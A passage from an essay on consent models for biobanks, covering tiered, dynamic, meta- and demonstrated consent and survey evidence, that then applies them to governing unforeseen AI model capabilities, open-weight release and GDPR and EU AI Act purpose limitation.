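Under tiered consent, the donor answers several extra questions on the enrolment form. According to *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022), these typically cover which diseases researchers may study, whether the biobank may share data with other institutions, and whether the donor wants to hear about unexpected findings. A donor might allow only cancer research, for example, or allow everything. Some studies already use a limited version, in which donors say whether private companies may use their material.

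Donors normally make these choices only once, so the biobank never has to interpret an unanswered message, but it must decide what an empty box means. When researchers apply, staff or a committee compare the new study with the boxes each donor ticked. They can do this only if a record of the choices stays with the sample, which may pass through several laboratories. Wiertz and Boldt mention a proposal for standard labels that every laboratory could use, and warn that without a clear process nobody can guarantee that later researchers will respect donors' choices.

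The pacifist ticked "cancer" and refused commercial use. The applicants work at a university, and damaged DNA can lead to cancer, so a committee could reasonably decide that her consent covers the study. She would not hear about it. She could have refused military funding if the form had asked about it, but the people who wrote the form would have had to think of that question eight years earlier.

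### Changing choices over time

*Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a platform that grew out of a project with three Oxford biobanks between 2008 and 2012. Each donor has a personal page that shows how researchers are using their samples and data. Donors can use the page to give broad consent, ask to decide case by case, or choose different settings for different types of research. They also choose how often the biobank contacts them and whether it does so by letter, email or text message. Someone whose illness gets worse can switch off all contact for a while. People without internet access could use the page with the help of a relative or a health professional.

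*Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (Teare, Prictor and Kaye, 2020) describes several research projects that have since tried the idea. One resulting platform is CTRL, an Australian system for genomic research. Users can change their choices about future use of their data and indicate whether they want results returned to them.

A donor's choices travel with the sample or data as a "sticky policy", a set of rules that software can read, so a laboratory that receives the data also receives the limits on its use. When a new study begins recruiting, the platform can identify the donors whose settings allow it. Because the platform can handle specific, tiered or broad choices, Wiertz and Boldt treat it as a way of managing consent rather than a separate kind of consent.

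If the pacifist has asked to decide case by case, she receives a message about the radiation study. If the message mentions the army, she can refuse the study and leave her sample available for other research. If she does not reply, the outcome depends on the default. Kaye and colleagues allow for both "opt-in" settings, under which silence counts as refusal, and "opt-out" settings, under which it counts as consent. They also let the biobank decide which options to offer.

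If she has instead given broad consent to cancer research, someone at the biobank must decide whether the radiation study counts. Software can match studies to donors only after a person has labelled each study. Sheehan and colleagues point out that deciding whether a study fits the consent can take interpretation even when the original consent was quite specific. In this case the dynamic platform protects her no better than the paper form did, unless she logs in and reads about the study in time.

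### Choosing how to be asked

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm designed meta-consent for a whole health system rather than a single biobank. *Meta consent* (2015) describes applying it to medical records as well as tissue, including data that hospitals already hold. Health authorities would first decide whether any research should go ahead without consent. Each citizen would then fill in an online table of types of data and types of research. For each type, they would choose to be asked about every study or to give broad consent, blanket consent or blanket refusal. If a study fell into two categories, the stricter choice would apply.

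Ploug and Holm suggest making this choice compulsory when people come of age and gain other democratic rights. Parents would choose for younger children. People who did not fill in the table might be reminded when they saw a doctor or used a government website, or the system could treat them as having given broad consent by default. It is hard to regard this default as consent, since these people have agreed to nothing. It would be more accurate to call it a rule that lets research proceed until someone objects.

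When Ploug and Holm tested the idea in Denmark, they offered five categories of research: public, private commercial, private non-commercial, Danish and international. None concerned defence. If the pacifist were Danish and had given blanket consent to public and Danish research, her own country's army could fund the radiation study at a public university without anyone asking her. If a foreign army paid, the study might also count as international. If she had asked to decide on international research case by case, that stricter choice would apply and she would receive a request. Whether she was asked would then depend on which army was paying, although she objects to all of them.

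### What donors say they want

Many people object to particular kinds of research. In June 2014, De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,599 US adults in *The moral concerns of biobank donors*. At first, 68% said they would donate samples for any study that a biobank allowed. The researchers then described research that might trouble some donors, such as work on vaccines against biological weapons, for which the government might have to develop weapons of its own. Their figures imply that about 57% would still donate if this were a possible use, and only about half if researchers might use the samples to improve abortion methods.

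In *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) report that the same people rated five policies. The survey used the term "blanket consent" for a policy under which a committee would review every study, which most bioethicists would call broad consent.

| Policy | Found it unacceptable | Called it the worst |
|---|---|---|
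| Broad consent | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| Broad consent with a warning about moral concerns | 28.1% | 4.2% |
| Broad consent with information on current projects and a right to withdraw | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| Broad consent with a list of research types that donors can exclude | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Consent to each study | 43.0% | 45.0% |

Large minorities rejected both extremes. Somewhat more people rejected the fourth policy, a form of tiered consent, than rejected a simple warning. The wording may partly explain this, because respondents read that such a list might cost more and leave less money for research, but did not read this about the warning.

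People answer differently when they see only one consent policy than when they compare several. *A Survey of U.S Adults’ Opinions* (Kaufman, Baker and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 2,601 people to read one of eight descriptions of consent for a planned national study. Of those who read about broad consent, 64% said they would share their samples and data, compared with 72% for consent to each study, 75% for a menu of choices and 73% for dynamic consent. But half of the descriptions also promised a website where donors could see which studies were using their information and what each had learned. Among people who read about the website, willingness to share was essentially the same for all four models.

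In *Public attitudes toward consent and data sharing in biobank research*, Sanderson and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger experiment with patients of 11 US healthcare systems. They randomly assigned people to read about tiered consent with controlled data sharing, broad consent with controlled sharing, or broad consent with open sharing. About 66% were willing to join a biobank, and the type of consent made no difference. But only 13,000 of the 82,328 eligible people completed the survey, and people who ignore surveys may also ignore a biobank's messages.

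Together, these results suggest that offering more choices does little to increase recruitment, at least if donors can find out what researchers are doing. The choices can still be worth offering, because a biobank might recruit just as many people under broad consent but use some of their samples in research they would have refused. De Vries and colleagues cite a review of earlier US studies that found the same contrast. Slight majorities accepted broad consent when it was the only option, but only a minority preferred it when there were alternatives.

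People who have already taken part in research also give mixed answers. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* (2015) reviews studies of their views. In one study, 59.8% of 279 participants wanted some limit on their consent and 29.7% wanted to hear from researchers before any new study. In another, 85.9% accepted that regional ethics committees would decide for them. These views are consistent if a donor wants limits and trusts a committee to apply them.

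### The Danish test of meta-consent

Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, tested whether people could use meta-consent. In May 2016 they invited 1,000 Danish adults to record their preferences in a smartphone app. Of these, 188 had no suitable device and 407 declined. The 221 people who completed the task were somewhat better educated than the general population.

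Very few respondents refused research outright, but their choices varied with who would do the research. For private commercial research, 62.0% wanted to be asked about every study and 15.4% gave blanket consent, compared with 29.9% and 45.2% for public research. A single broad consent form would not capture these differences. Nearly nine in ten respondents thought it important for citizens to have such choices.

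The app also recorded how long people took. Half of them spent 30 seconds or less on the page about types of research, and half finished the whole process, including a short questionnaire, in under four and a half minutes. About a third opened at least one of the additional explanations. More than three-quarters said that the choices were easy to understand, but Ploug and Holm did not test whether people had understood them, and they recommend that future trials do so.

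The test lasted a few minutes, but meta-consent is supposed to work for a lifetime. People would have to revisit their choices as research and their own opinions changed, and answer every consent request they had chosen to receive. A survey or a single session with an app cannot show whether they would do this.

### Consent fatigue and unanswered messages

Critics worry that dynamic consent would bring back *consent fatigue*, in which donors ignore repeated requests or approve them unread. Wiertz and Boldt find the worry reasonable because people already click through the privacy terms on websites. Consent fatigue is most serious for donors who must approve each study separately.

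Kaye and colleagues reply that donors on a dynamic platform can give broad consent and turn off the updates, then become more involved later if they wish. Ploug and Holm similarly answer that under meta-consent people receive requests only in the categories they care about. These replies work for donors who choose to receive fewer messages, but not for donors who simply stop opening them.

Sheehan and colleagues describe two ways a biobank can tell donors about new studies. If it sends donors every choice, they may tire of the requests. If it posts the choices online, donors need to know how often to check and how long they have to respond. In either case, a biobank that treats silence as agreement may end up with "broad or blanket consent by default", which the platform was supposed to avoid.

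Taking silence as refusal also has drawbacks. Ploug and Holm cite studies in which between 40% and 90% of people agreed to further use of their health data when researchers asked. At the lower end, a biobank would lose more than half of its data, and it would probably lose more from some groups than from others. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* (2023) reports that in the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, people who were Black, had less education or income, or had less trust in healthcare were more reluctant to take part. Research that leaves these groups out may produce treatments that work less well for them.

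A biobank could at least record whether a donor chose broad consent or never answered. It could then allow a military study to use samples only from donors who chose broad consent, while using samples from both groups for research that hardly anyone opposes. Someone would have to decide which research is controversial enough for silence to count as refusal.

Some philosophers think biobanks can do without these systems. Neil Manson, who helped develop the view of consent as a waiver, accepts that a biobank may offer meta-consent, but in *The case against meta-consent* (2019) he argues against it because it is "both burdensome and ethically omissible". By "omissible" he means that a biobank does nothing wrong by leaving it out. That claim depends on broad consent already being good enough. Anyone who accepts that donors can validly delegate their choices has reason to agree with him.

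### Who writes the list of choices

Any list of categories reflects the opinions of the people who wrote it. They might separate commercial from public research because they expected donors to worry about profit, and leave out military funding because they expected no one to mind it. Mikkelsen and colleagues, who defend broad consent, consider tiered consent unjust for this reason.

Wiertz and Boldt offer two replies. The first is that a donor whose concerns are missing from the list can ask to approve each study separately, if the form allows it. This would protect the pacifist, but she would have to read about hundreds of harmless studies to catch the few she opposes. The second is to let the public help write the list, which would probably improve the categories but would still miss concerns that few people share or that nobody has thought of yet.

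Unlike a paper form, a dynamic platform can add a category after a new concern appears. The biobank could ask all its donors about military funding, but it would have no recorded preference for those who did not reply and would again have to decide how to interpret their silence.

Sheehan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, called the "authority problem". They ask why donors should control the terms on which they take part in research, as well as whether they take part. They think research is more like volunteering for an aid project overseas than ordering in a sandwich shop. A customer may choose every filling because lunch is their own business. A plane passenger chooses whether to board but cannot change the destination after take-off. An aid volunteer accepts a programme that others have designed, because the people it helps depend on volunteers who keep their commitments.

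Sheehan and colleagues note that supporters of dynamic and meta-consent already let researchers limit donors' choices, without explaining when this is justified. Sheehan and colleagues propose openly giving this power to researchers and a governing body. Donors would accept or decline the whole arrangement and could later withdraw on terms set out in advance. The governing body could still offer case-by-case choices if it thought them useful.

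The comparison with volunteers works best for studies that follow the same people for decades, since the results become less reliable if many of them leave. It is less convincing when a donor wants to stay in the biobank but refuse one study that has not started. The pacifist's refusal would deprive the army study of one sample and would not affect the cancer research. Refusals would be a serious problem only if many donors made them, and in that case the biobank should probably want to know that so many object.

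Expertise also justifies less than Sheehan and colleagues suggest. Scientists know better than donors how many samples a study needs and which tests to run, but this does not qualify them to decide whether helping an army is acceptable. Sheehan and colleagues would give patients and the public seats on the governing body, but they value evidence about donors' wishes mainly because it helps researchers design programmes that people will join. Others want donors to share in the decision itself. In Kaufman and colleagues' survey, deciding which kinds of research are appropriate was among the tasks people most wanted participants to be involved in.

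Wiertz and Boldt conclude that no consent model is best everywhere. They think broad consent is easier to accept where data are secure, people trust the health system and society agrees on which research is unethical. Where these conditions are missing, donors need more specific choices. Military research is a difficult case even in a country with secure data and trusted hospitals, because reasonable people disagree about it.

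### Demonstrated consent

*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024) proposes "demonstrated consent", which tries to keep donors informed without asking them to manage their choices. Donors first consent to certain fields of research. The biobank then creates a unique digital token for each sample on a blockchain, a shared record whose earlier entries are very hard to change, and records every planned or completed use there. A chatbot built on a large language model explains the entries to any donor who asks, and donors can change or withdraw their consent.

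Barnes and colleagues believe this avoids consent fatigue, because donors don't have to do anything. Barnes is affiliated with the company AminoChain as well as with Harvard Medical School. *Consent, Legal Certainty and the Need for Governance* (Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), a reply that Holm co-wrote, describes the proposal as "essentially an extension of Dynamic Consent" when a single biobank uses it. This is largely right. Kaye and colleagues had already described a page where donors could see how researchers were using their samples, change their choices and ignore the messages if they preferred. The chatbot, the blockchain and the plan to connect many biobanks are new, but the donor's choices are much the same.

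Bartlett and colleagues also see a legal difficulty in letting a chatbot adapt its explanation to each person. Two donors might agree to the same study after reading quite different explanations. If one explanation left out the army's role, it would be hard to establish what that donor had agreed to.

Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, ask what happens to donors who never use the chatbot. These donors might remain under broad consent, or the biobank might require them to review their choices from time to time. Under broad consent, the pacifist's sample goes to the army study unless she thinks to ask about it. Required reviews bring back the requests that the system was supposed to remove. Alexiou and colleagues also doubt the need for a blockchain. Under the proposal, a service provider would run it privately and donors would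 see it only through the chatbot, so they could not check the record themselves, and an ordinary database might do as well.

### What a donor can take back

Donors can withdraw under all of these models, but withdrawal can mean different things. Sheehan and colleagues distinguish "hard withdrawal", in which the donor leaves completely, from withdrawal only from future uses. Many biobanks don't let donors refuse one type of research and stay in the rest, so a pacifist who wants to keep her blood out of military studies may have to withdraw it from cancer research too. Kaye and colleagues think dynamic consent could keep more donors in a biobank by letting them refuse only some types of research.

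After a complete withdrawal, a biobank can destroy any blood and delete any records it still holds, and refuse to supply them for new studies. Biobanks can do this on a large scale. In *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, De Vries and colleagues report that parents in Texas sued successfully after discovering that researchers were using blood spots taken from newborn babies without the parents' knowledge. The lawsuit led to the destruction of more than 5 million samples.

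A biobank can destroy a donor's sample only if staff can find it. If they have permanently removed the link between samples and names to protect donors' privacy, they may not know which sample to destroy, and the donor may be unable to withdraw.

Material that has left the biobank is harder to control. Staff can ask researchers to delete their copies, and an honest laboratory can learn of a donor's withdrawal through a sticky policy attached to the data. Neither measure works on a copy that someone has stolen or separated from its rules, such as the UK Biobank data advertised for sale in April 2026. Staff cannot recover blood used up in an experiment, and researchers cannot remove one person's contribution from a published average without repeating the analysis.

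Demonstrated consent could add to the problem, because a blockchain is designed to keep its entries permanently. Alexiou and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the right to erasure in European data protection law. Barnes and colleagues suggest forms of encryption that might help, but have not shown how they would work in practice. If the pacifist withdrew after reading about the finished radiation study, the biobank could destroy the rest of her blood. But the army would keep the findings, and the blockchain might keep a permanent record that her sample had contributed to them.

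## What carries over from biobanks to AI models

Consent suits biobanks partly because the same person, the donor, supplies the sample, decides whether others may use it, and bears most of the risk if her data leak or if researchers do something she thinks wrong. With an AI model, these roles usually belong to different people. Writers, photographers and patients supply the data, a developer and its customers decide on the uses, and the harm may fall on someone who has dealt with none of them.

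### The two cases side by side

| In a biobank | Closest counterpart in AI | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | People whose text, images or records went into training | Most never agreed, and they do not decide how others use the model |
| Sample | The trained model | One model draws on data from a vast number of people |
| Biobank | The developer | A developer usually sells access and has competitors |
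| Access committee | The developer's staff who decide on access, sometimes with a regulator | They seldom see a description of each use |
| Researcher | Deployers and users | Many have no fixed project, and nobody keeps a list of those who download an open-weight model |

With both biobanks and AI models, someone has to give permission before anyone knows all the uses. Under broad consent, ethics committees usually check each new use, according to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*. A hospital that approves a model could have a committee do the same.

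Asking again also takes a lot of work in both cases. UK Biobank would have to contact half a million people. A hospital that wants to widen its own approval need only ask a committee or a few managers, but its staff may think of new questions for the model every day. The biobanks' main reason for giving up specific consent is therefore weaker for hospitals. A hospital could decide separately on each important new use, provided someone notices which uses are important.

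### Whose consent the proposals for AI seek

The people who supply training data are the nearest thing AI has to donors, and most proposals for consent in AI concern them. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, ask what people agree to when they let a developer train a model on their data. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They argue that people can consent to the initial use of their data but not, in any meaningful way, to the many outputs that a model may later produce. They call this a "consent gap" and trace it to three problems:

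- The *scope problem* is that nobody can foresee the outputs. A voice actor may agree to make recordings for audiobooks, and the resulting model may later imitate the actor endorsing a politician.
- The *temporality problem* is that people cannot really withdraw. Their data have already shaped the model's parameters, and removing that influence may mean training the model again.
- The *autonomy trap* is that people may lose some of their freedom by consenting. For example, someone who shares their financial history may help to build a system that later restricts their access to credit.

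The scope problem is Árnason's objection to biobanks applied to AI models, and the reply that people can let a known body decide for them partly works here too. But the body has to exist before people agree, and a developer that copies text from the web without telling anyone provides no such body and asks no one to agree. The temporality problem is worse for models than for biobanks, because people can keep using a model to produce new imitations of an actor's voice, while a published average that includes a donor's data never changes.

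Pistilli and Trevelin want developers and policymakers to take on more of the responsibility, because nobody can manage separate choices across thousands of services. They are also interested in Manson and O'Neill's view of consent as a waiver.

Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, discuss companies' use of patients' therapy transcripts to train chatbots. They compare the transcripts to Henrietta Lacks's cells, which researchers took without her consent in 1951 and laboratories could multiply indefinitely. Many patients have only clicked "I agree" on terms that few people read. Patients who get therapy through their employer may have to accept the terms or go without care. Larrauri and colleagues would require companies to ask for consent to training separately from consent to treatment. They would also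 give patients seats on the boards that govern these systems, and suggest dynamic and meta-consent as ways to let patients control later uses.

*Consentful-by-design* (Linardos, Willem and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the owners of intellectual property, whose work developers copy without payment. It borrows remedies from medical AI, including keeping records of where data came from and *federated learning*, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records.

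*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes the closest equivalent to tiered consent. Rights holders would set conditions, and a software agent would check each user's request against them before the model responded. A singer might allow imitations of her voice in parodies but not in advertisements. The handbook chapter *Consent* describes a similar idea for health research, in which people record their preferences, a computer answers requests for them, and they review its answers afterwards. For AI, the check is reliable only if the developer runs the model, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

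These proposals would give contributors more control over their data and work, but they would not settle who may use a newly discovered capability, because contributors have no authority over the people it might harm. Even if every programmer whose code helped to train Claude Mythos Preview had signed a consent form, those signatures would not permit anyone to attack a stranger's website using flaws the model found.

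### Harm to people whom nobody asked

Medical research can also affect people who never signed a consent form. The Havasupai migration study concerned the whole tribe, and some other studies put outsiders in physical danger. In a human challenge study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, which they might pass on to their neighbours. Some ethicists would seek consent from the people or communities at risk, according to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*. Researchers can avoid the need for that consent by isolating the volunteers until the risk to others is close to zero, but isolation is hard on the volunteers.

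Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, notes that US rules set no specific limit on risks to bystanders and do not require their consent. He adds that if bystanders had the same right to refuse as volunteers, almost no research could go ahead, because one refusal could stop a trial even if the only burden on that person was more trouble finding a parking space near the clinic.

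Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, also denies that people have a general right to refuse risks. When he drives, he exposes pedestrians to a tiny risk of death. If he stays at home instead, he very slightly raises the risk that his floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If the pedestrians and the neighbour could each forbid the risk to them, he could neither drive nor stay at home.

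Steel's examples show why consent is not always enough to authorise a risk. A volunteer can consent to a risk to herself, but her signature does not give anyone the standing to let a trial endanger her neighbours. Similarly, a user's consent is not enough to authorise the use of a model that can find flaws in other people's software. Permission must come from a body that can speak for the people at risk. This matters less for uses that affect hardly anyone else, such as summarising one's own notes.

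### Powers that nobody knew of

Anthropic did not know in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could break HAWK. *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* (Lewis and Holm, 2022) describes much the same uncertainty about biological samples. The staff of a biobank know roughly what a tube of blood is, even if they cannot predict what researchers will study with it. But scientists can turn skin or blood cells into stem cells and grow these into *organoids*, small structures that share some features of a real organ. In principle, organoids can imitate any tissue in the body. A person who gave skin for one study might not have guessed that it could grow into something like brain tissue, and might feel differently about that than about a skin sample.

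Undiscovered capabilities therefore do not invalidate the comparison with biobanks. The way people discover them is a larger difference. Growing an organoid takes equipment, time and usually an approved project, so a committee can consider the work first. A user can discover an AI model's capability by typing a question, and has already used it by the time the answer appears. This happened when the member of staff first asked the hospital's model about dementia, so a committee could decide only whether to allow that use again.

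Whoever approves a model should therefore say in advance what users must do if they discover an unexpected capability, including whom to tell and whether to stop. Biobanks need such a rule less, because researchers normally have to apply before trying something new.

### Many users and no committee

A popular chatbot may have many millions of users. Unlike researchers who apply to UK Biobank, they never describe a project to anyone, and no committee could read all their requests. News of a capability can also spread quickly, because one user can post a prompt that thousands copy the same day.

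The developer of a hosted model can still control some uses by filtering requests, closing accounts and restricting certain functions to users it has checked. These measures do part of an access committee's work, but they check only who a user is or what a single request contains, which reveals little about the user's purpose. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may own the program or may be planning to break into it. Uses of a hosted model can therefore still be authorised, but the developer decides instead of an access committee, and it knows little about the purpose.

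Open-weight models have no equivalent of a biobank's access committee. The developer can write a licence that forbids certain uses, but has no technical means of stopping people who ignore it. Release is close to blanket consent, except that the developer gives it on behalf of everyone the model might affect. A biobank would be in a similar position if it sent living cells, which anyone could multiply, to everyone who asked. Anyone with standing to refuse must do so before release, when people know least about the model.

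### Technology as a social experiment

Some philosophers have applied principles of research ethics other than consent to technology. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) defines a technology as experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. The paper's examples include Google Glass and self-driving vehicles, but a general-purpose model whose capabilities are still being discovered also fits the definition well.

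Two engineering ethicists, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, had already proposed informed consent as the test for such experiments. Where nobody could identify all the people affected, they would accept wide publicity and the consent of a group representing those people. Van de Poel rejects this because requiring unanimity would let one person block a technology, however much it would benefit everyone else, and he doubts that a majority's agreement still counts as consent. He adds that the information a rational person would need may not exist yet.

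He therefore went back to three sets of rules for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule. He sorted their requirements under the principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly, and rewrote them for technology. The result is a set of 16 conditions:

- To limit harm, people should first use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. They should then monitor the experiment, be able and willing to change or stop it, contain its risks, scale it up deliberately, avoid becoming locked in to the technology, and avoid weakening society's resilience.
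- To do good, they should have reason to expect social benefits and should make clear who is responsible for what.
- To respect autonomy, they should inform the people affected, obtain approval from democratically legitimised bodies, and let those people influence the experiment and withdraw from it.
- To act justly, they should protect vulnerable people, share hazards and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

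The developer of a hosted model can meet several of these conditions by starting with a small group of users, watching what they do and withdrawing the model if necessary. The developer of an open-weight model can test it thoroughly before release but cannot withdraw it afterwards.

The condition on withdrawal is hard to meet for both biobanks and AI models. People can stop using a chatbot, but they cannot withdraw from a society in which strangers use one to make fake intimate images of them. This gap is serious because van de Poel relies partly on withdrawal to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", in which a public body sacrifices a few people to benefit the rest. People who never chose to use the model would have to rely for protection on having a say in how it is run, and on fair treatment and compensation.

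Philosophers disagree about whether it helps to think of new technologies as social experiments. Peterson's *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) criticises three possible reasons for doing so. Van de Poel's *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013) describes an earlier objection by Peterson as a complaint that the approach replaces the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable.

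For general-purpose models, replacing that question seems reasonable. Nobody can say whether every use of a model is acceptable while some of its capabilities remain unknown, but people can decide whether to continue, on what scale and with what monitoring. The framework's weakness is that it does not say how to decide when a model meets some conditions and fails others, so a developer and its critics could both appeal to it. Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, rather than as an item on a checklist.

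### Decisions on behalf of the public

van de Poel's condition on democratic approval raises the question of what gives a public body the standing to accept risks for other people. Steel's answer is ordinary democratic politics. Citizens can campaign for rules on medical research, and the resulting laws speak for them, so researchers who obey the laws of a legitimate state already have the community's permission.

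Steel also explains why the most affected group should not always decide alone. A French trial tested DoxyPEP, a treatment to prevent bacterial sexually transmitted infections, in gay men. The results mattered especially to gay men in France, but any rise in antibiotic resistance could affect everyone there who is sexually active. Steel sees no natural boundary to the affected community. He thinks democratic states are the best available answer because they include the widest range of people through procedures that most of us accept.

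His argument is harder to apply to AI, because legislators cannot have considered a capability that nobody knew about. A law that does not mention the capability is weak evidence that the public accepts the risk. A legislature can deal with this by giving an agency the power to keep deciding, which resembles consent for governance with voters in place of donors. Lewis and Holm point out that consent for governance protects donors' collective interests, but not necessarily those of each donor, and the same limitation applies to voters.

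National borders add a further difficulty, because people in one country may be harmed by a model released in another, where they have no vote. Steel accepts that some states cannot speak for some of the people affected by research. He compares such groups to an unconscious patient without relatives, whom doctors treat in the patient's best interests. He suggests that researchers could test cheap reflective roof coatings without a community's formal permission, because hardly anyone wants to live in dangerous heat. A developer might make the same argument for a translation tool, but could not make it for a model that finds flaws in software, because that model would help both attackers and defenders and reasonable people might well vote against releasing it.

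Some proposals would involve public bodies before a model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests first requiring developers to notify the government of their largest planned training runs. Regulators might later require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually approve or refuse particular runs, as they do with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A body with public standing would then make the decision. But it would have to predict what the model could do, and its approval of the training could not reasonably count as approval of every capability people found later.

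A regulator also needs to know how much risk is acceptable. *Accountability of Generative AI* (2025) says that societies have broadly agreed on this for medicines and chemical plants but not for generative AI, and proposes a platform for public discussion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still treats the question as unsolved and says that affected members of the public should help to answer it, along with others. Until it is answered, a regulator may have the authority to decide but no agreed standard to apply.

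### The hospital on the day of discovery

The hospital whose model can infer dementia from discharge letters is an easier case because the inference mainly concerns patients whom staff can identify, so the hospital could ask them for permission. Staff need the hospital's permission to use the model in a new way, and the patients may also have a claim to decide what the hospital does with their letters. The table shows what each form of permission would allow as soon as staff discovered the capability.

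| Form of permission | What it covered at the start | What staff may do on the day of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Summaries of discharge letters for family doctors | Continue the summaries, but ask nothing about dementia |
| Broad | Uses that improve patients' care, after a committee has reviewed each one | Continue the summaries and apply to the committee, but wait for its decision before searching for dementia |
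| Tiered | Categories of use that each patient accepted or refused | Continue the summaries for patients who accepted them, and search only the letters of patients who accepted a category that includes new diagnoses |
| Dynamic | Summaries, with a message to patients about each new use | Continue the summaries and send the message, but search no letters until patients reply or a deadline passes |

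Specific permission gives the clearest answer, because the hospital approved only the summaries. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a similar permission for AI, a certificate that would let one system perform one clinical function in one hospital. It could carry conditions and an expiry date, and the issuer could suspend it. Because the certificate depends on the intended use as well as the model, it would not cover the search for dementia, even though the model had not changed. The drawback is that patients who might benefit from an early diagnosis would have to wait for a new certificate.

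Under broad permission, the committee could reasonably find that detecting dementia improves care. That finding is not enough, because the hospital has checked only the summaries' accuracy and does not know how often the model would wrongly suspect dementia. Patients may also object to the inference itself. In *Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Derive Social Determinants of Health Data*, a study of people in Canada, many participants wanted fully informed consent before AI inferred their social circumstances from medical records. Most of them wanted to opt in, and one said that proceeding without safeguards would be a "breach of trust". A committee that looked only at the wording of the permission could repeat UK Biobank's mistake with insurers.

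The committee could instead ask whether the new use would shock patients who heard about it later. Some biobank participants reason this way. *A qualitative study of participants’ views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* asked 24 people about imaginary research projects. When a project gave researchers access to police records, 17 wanted the biobank to ask for their consent again because they saw risks, including public distrust of the research. A secret search for dementia might cause similar distrust of the hospital.

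Tiered permission works only if the form includes a category that fits the new use. If a form offered "administration", "treatment" and "research", staff would disagree about which one covered a search for undiagnosed illness. It would help to also ask patients on the form whether they want to hear about unexpected findings, as some biobanks do.

Dynamic permission lets the hospital ask each patient about this particular search, but the patients it most needs to reach may struggle to answer. Someone with undiagnosed dementia may lose the message or fail to understand it. If the hospital leaves out patients who don't reply, the search will miss many of the people it could help, but if it includes them, it will search their letters without their having decided anything. The message may also frighten healthy patients.

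All four forms deal with future searches, but staff have already tried the question on several letters and now suspect that particular patients have dementia. Even if permission for more searches were refused, the hospital would still have to decide whether a doctor should review those letters and contact the patients, much as it would if a scan for a broken rib also showed a shadow on the lung.

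## How law ties permission to a purpose

Lawmakers have dealt with unforeseen uses before, so a hospital or regulator has existing rules to work from. European data protection law, the EU AI Act, US medicines law and US chemicals law all tie permission to a purpose. They differ in who states the purpose, what happens when a new use appears, and who enforces the limit.

### Personal data and the compatibility test

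Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the *controller*. It must state a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose when it collects the data, a rule called *purpose limitation*.

The controller may later use the data for something else if the person consents, if a law permits it, or if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Scientific research counts as compatible as long as researchers apply suitable safeguards. For other purposes, Article 6(4) lists five factors. The hospital whose model can infer dementia from discharge letters could apply them like this:

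- **The link between the purposes.** The letters exist so that family doctors can look after patients. A search for dementia also serves their care, so the link is close.
- **The context in which the controller collected the data.** Patients expect staff to read their letters, but may not expect software to look for an illness unrelated to their visit.
- **The nature of the data.** Health data have special protection, which counts against a new use.
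- **The possible consequences for the person.** A correct result could bring earlier treatment. A wrong one could frighten a healthy patient, and either could affect someone's driving licence.
- **Safeguards.** The hospital could replace names with codes during the search and have a doctor check each result before it enters the record.

The factors have no fixed weights, and controllers may consider others. The hospital could reasonably find the search compatible, but it would also need a legal ground for using health data and would have to tell patients before starting. Nearly every factor would count against selling the results to an insurer.

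The controller applies this test itself, and it often wants a particular answer. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, note that companies rarely collect customer data explicitly to train machine learning models, but frequently want to reuse it later for prediction, advertising or profiling. A data protection authority may later disagree with the controller's judgement, and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

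### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, works more like product safety law. The *provider*, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, states the system's *intended purpose*. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

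The intended purpose largely determines whether a system is *high-risk*. Systems that rank job applicants are high-risk, as are many medical devices that use AI. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale.

Providers must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The maker of a tool for ranking applicants should expect some managers to use it to decide whom to promote, but could hardly foresee a use that depends on a capability nobody has seen. Once users have publicised the capability, that use becomes easy to foresee.

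If someone does put a system to a new purpose, Article 25 can make them responsible for it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
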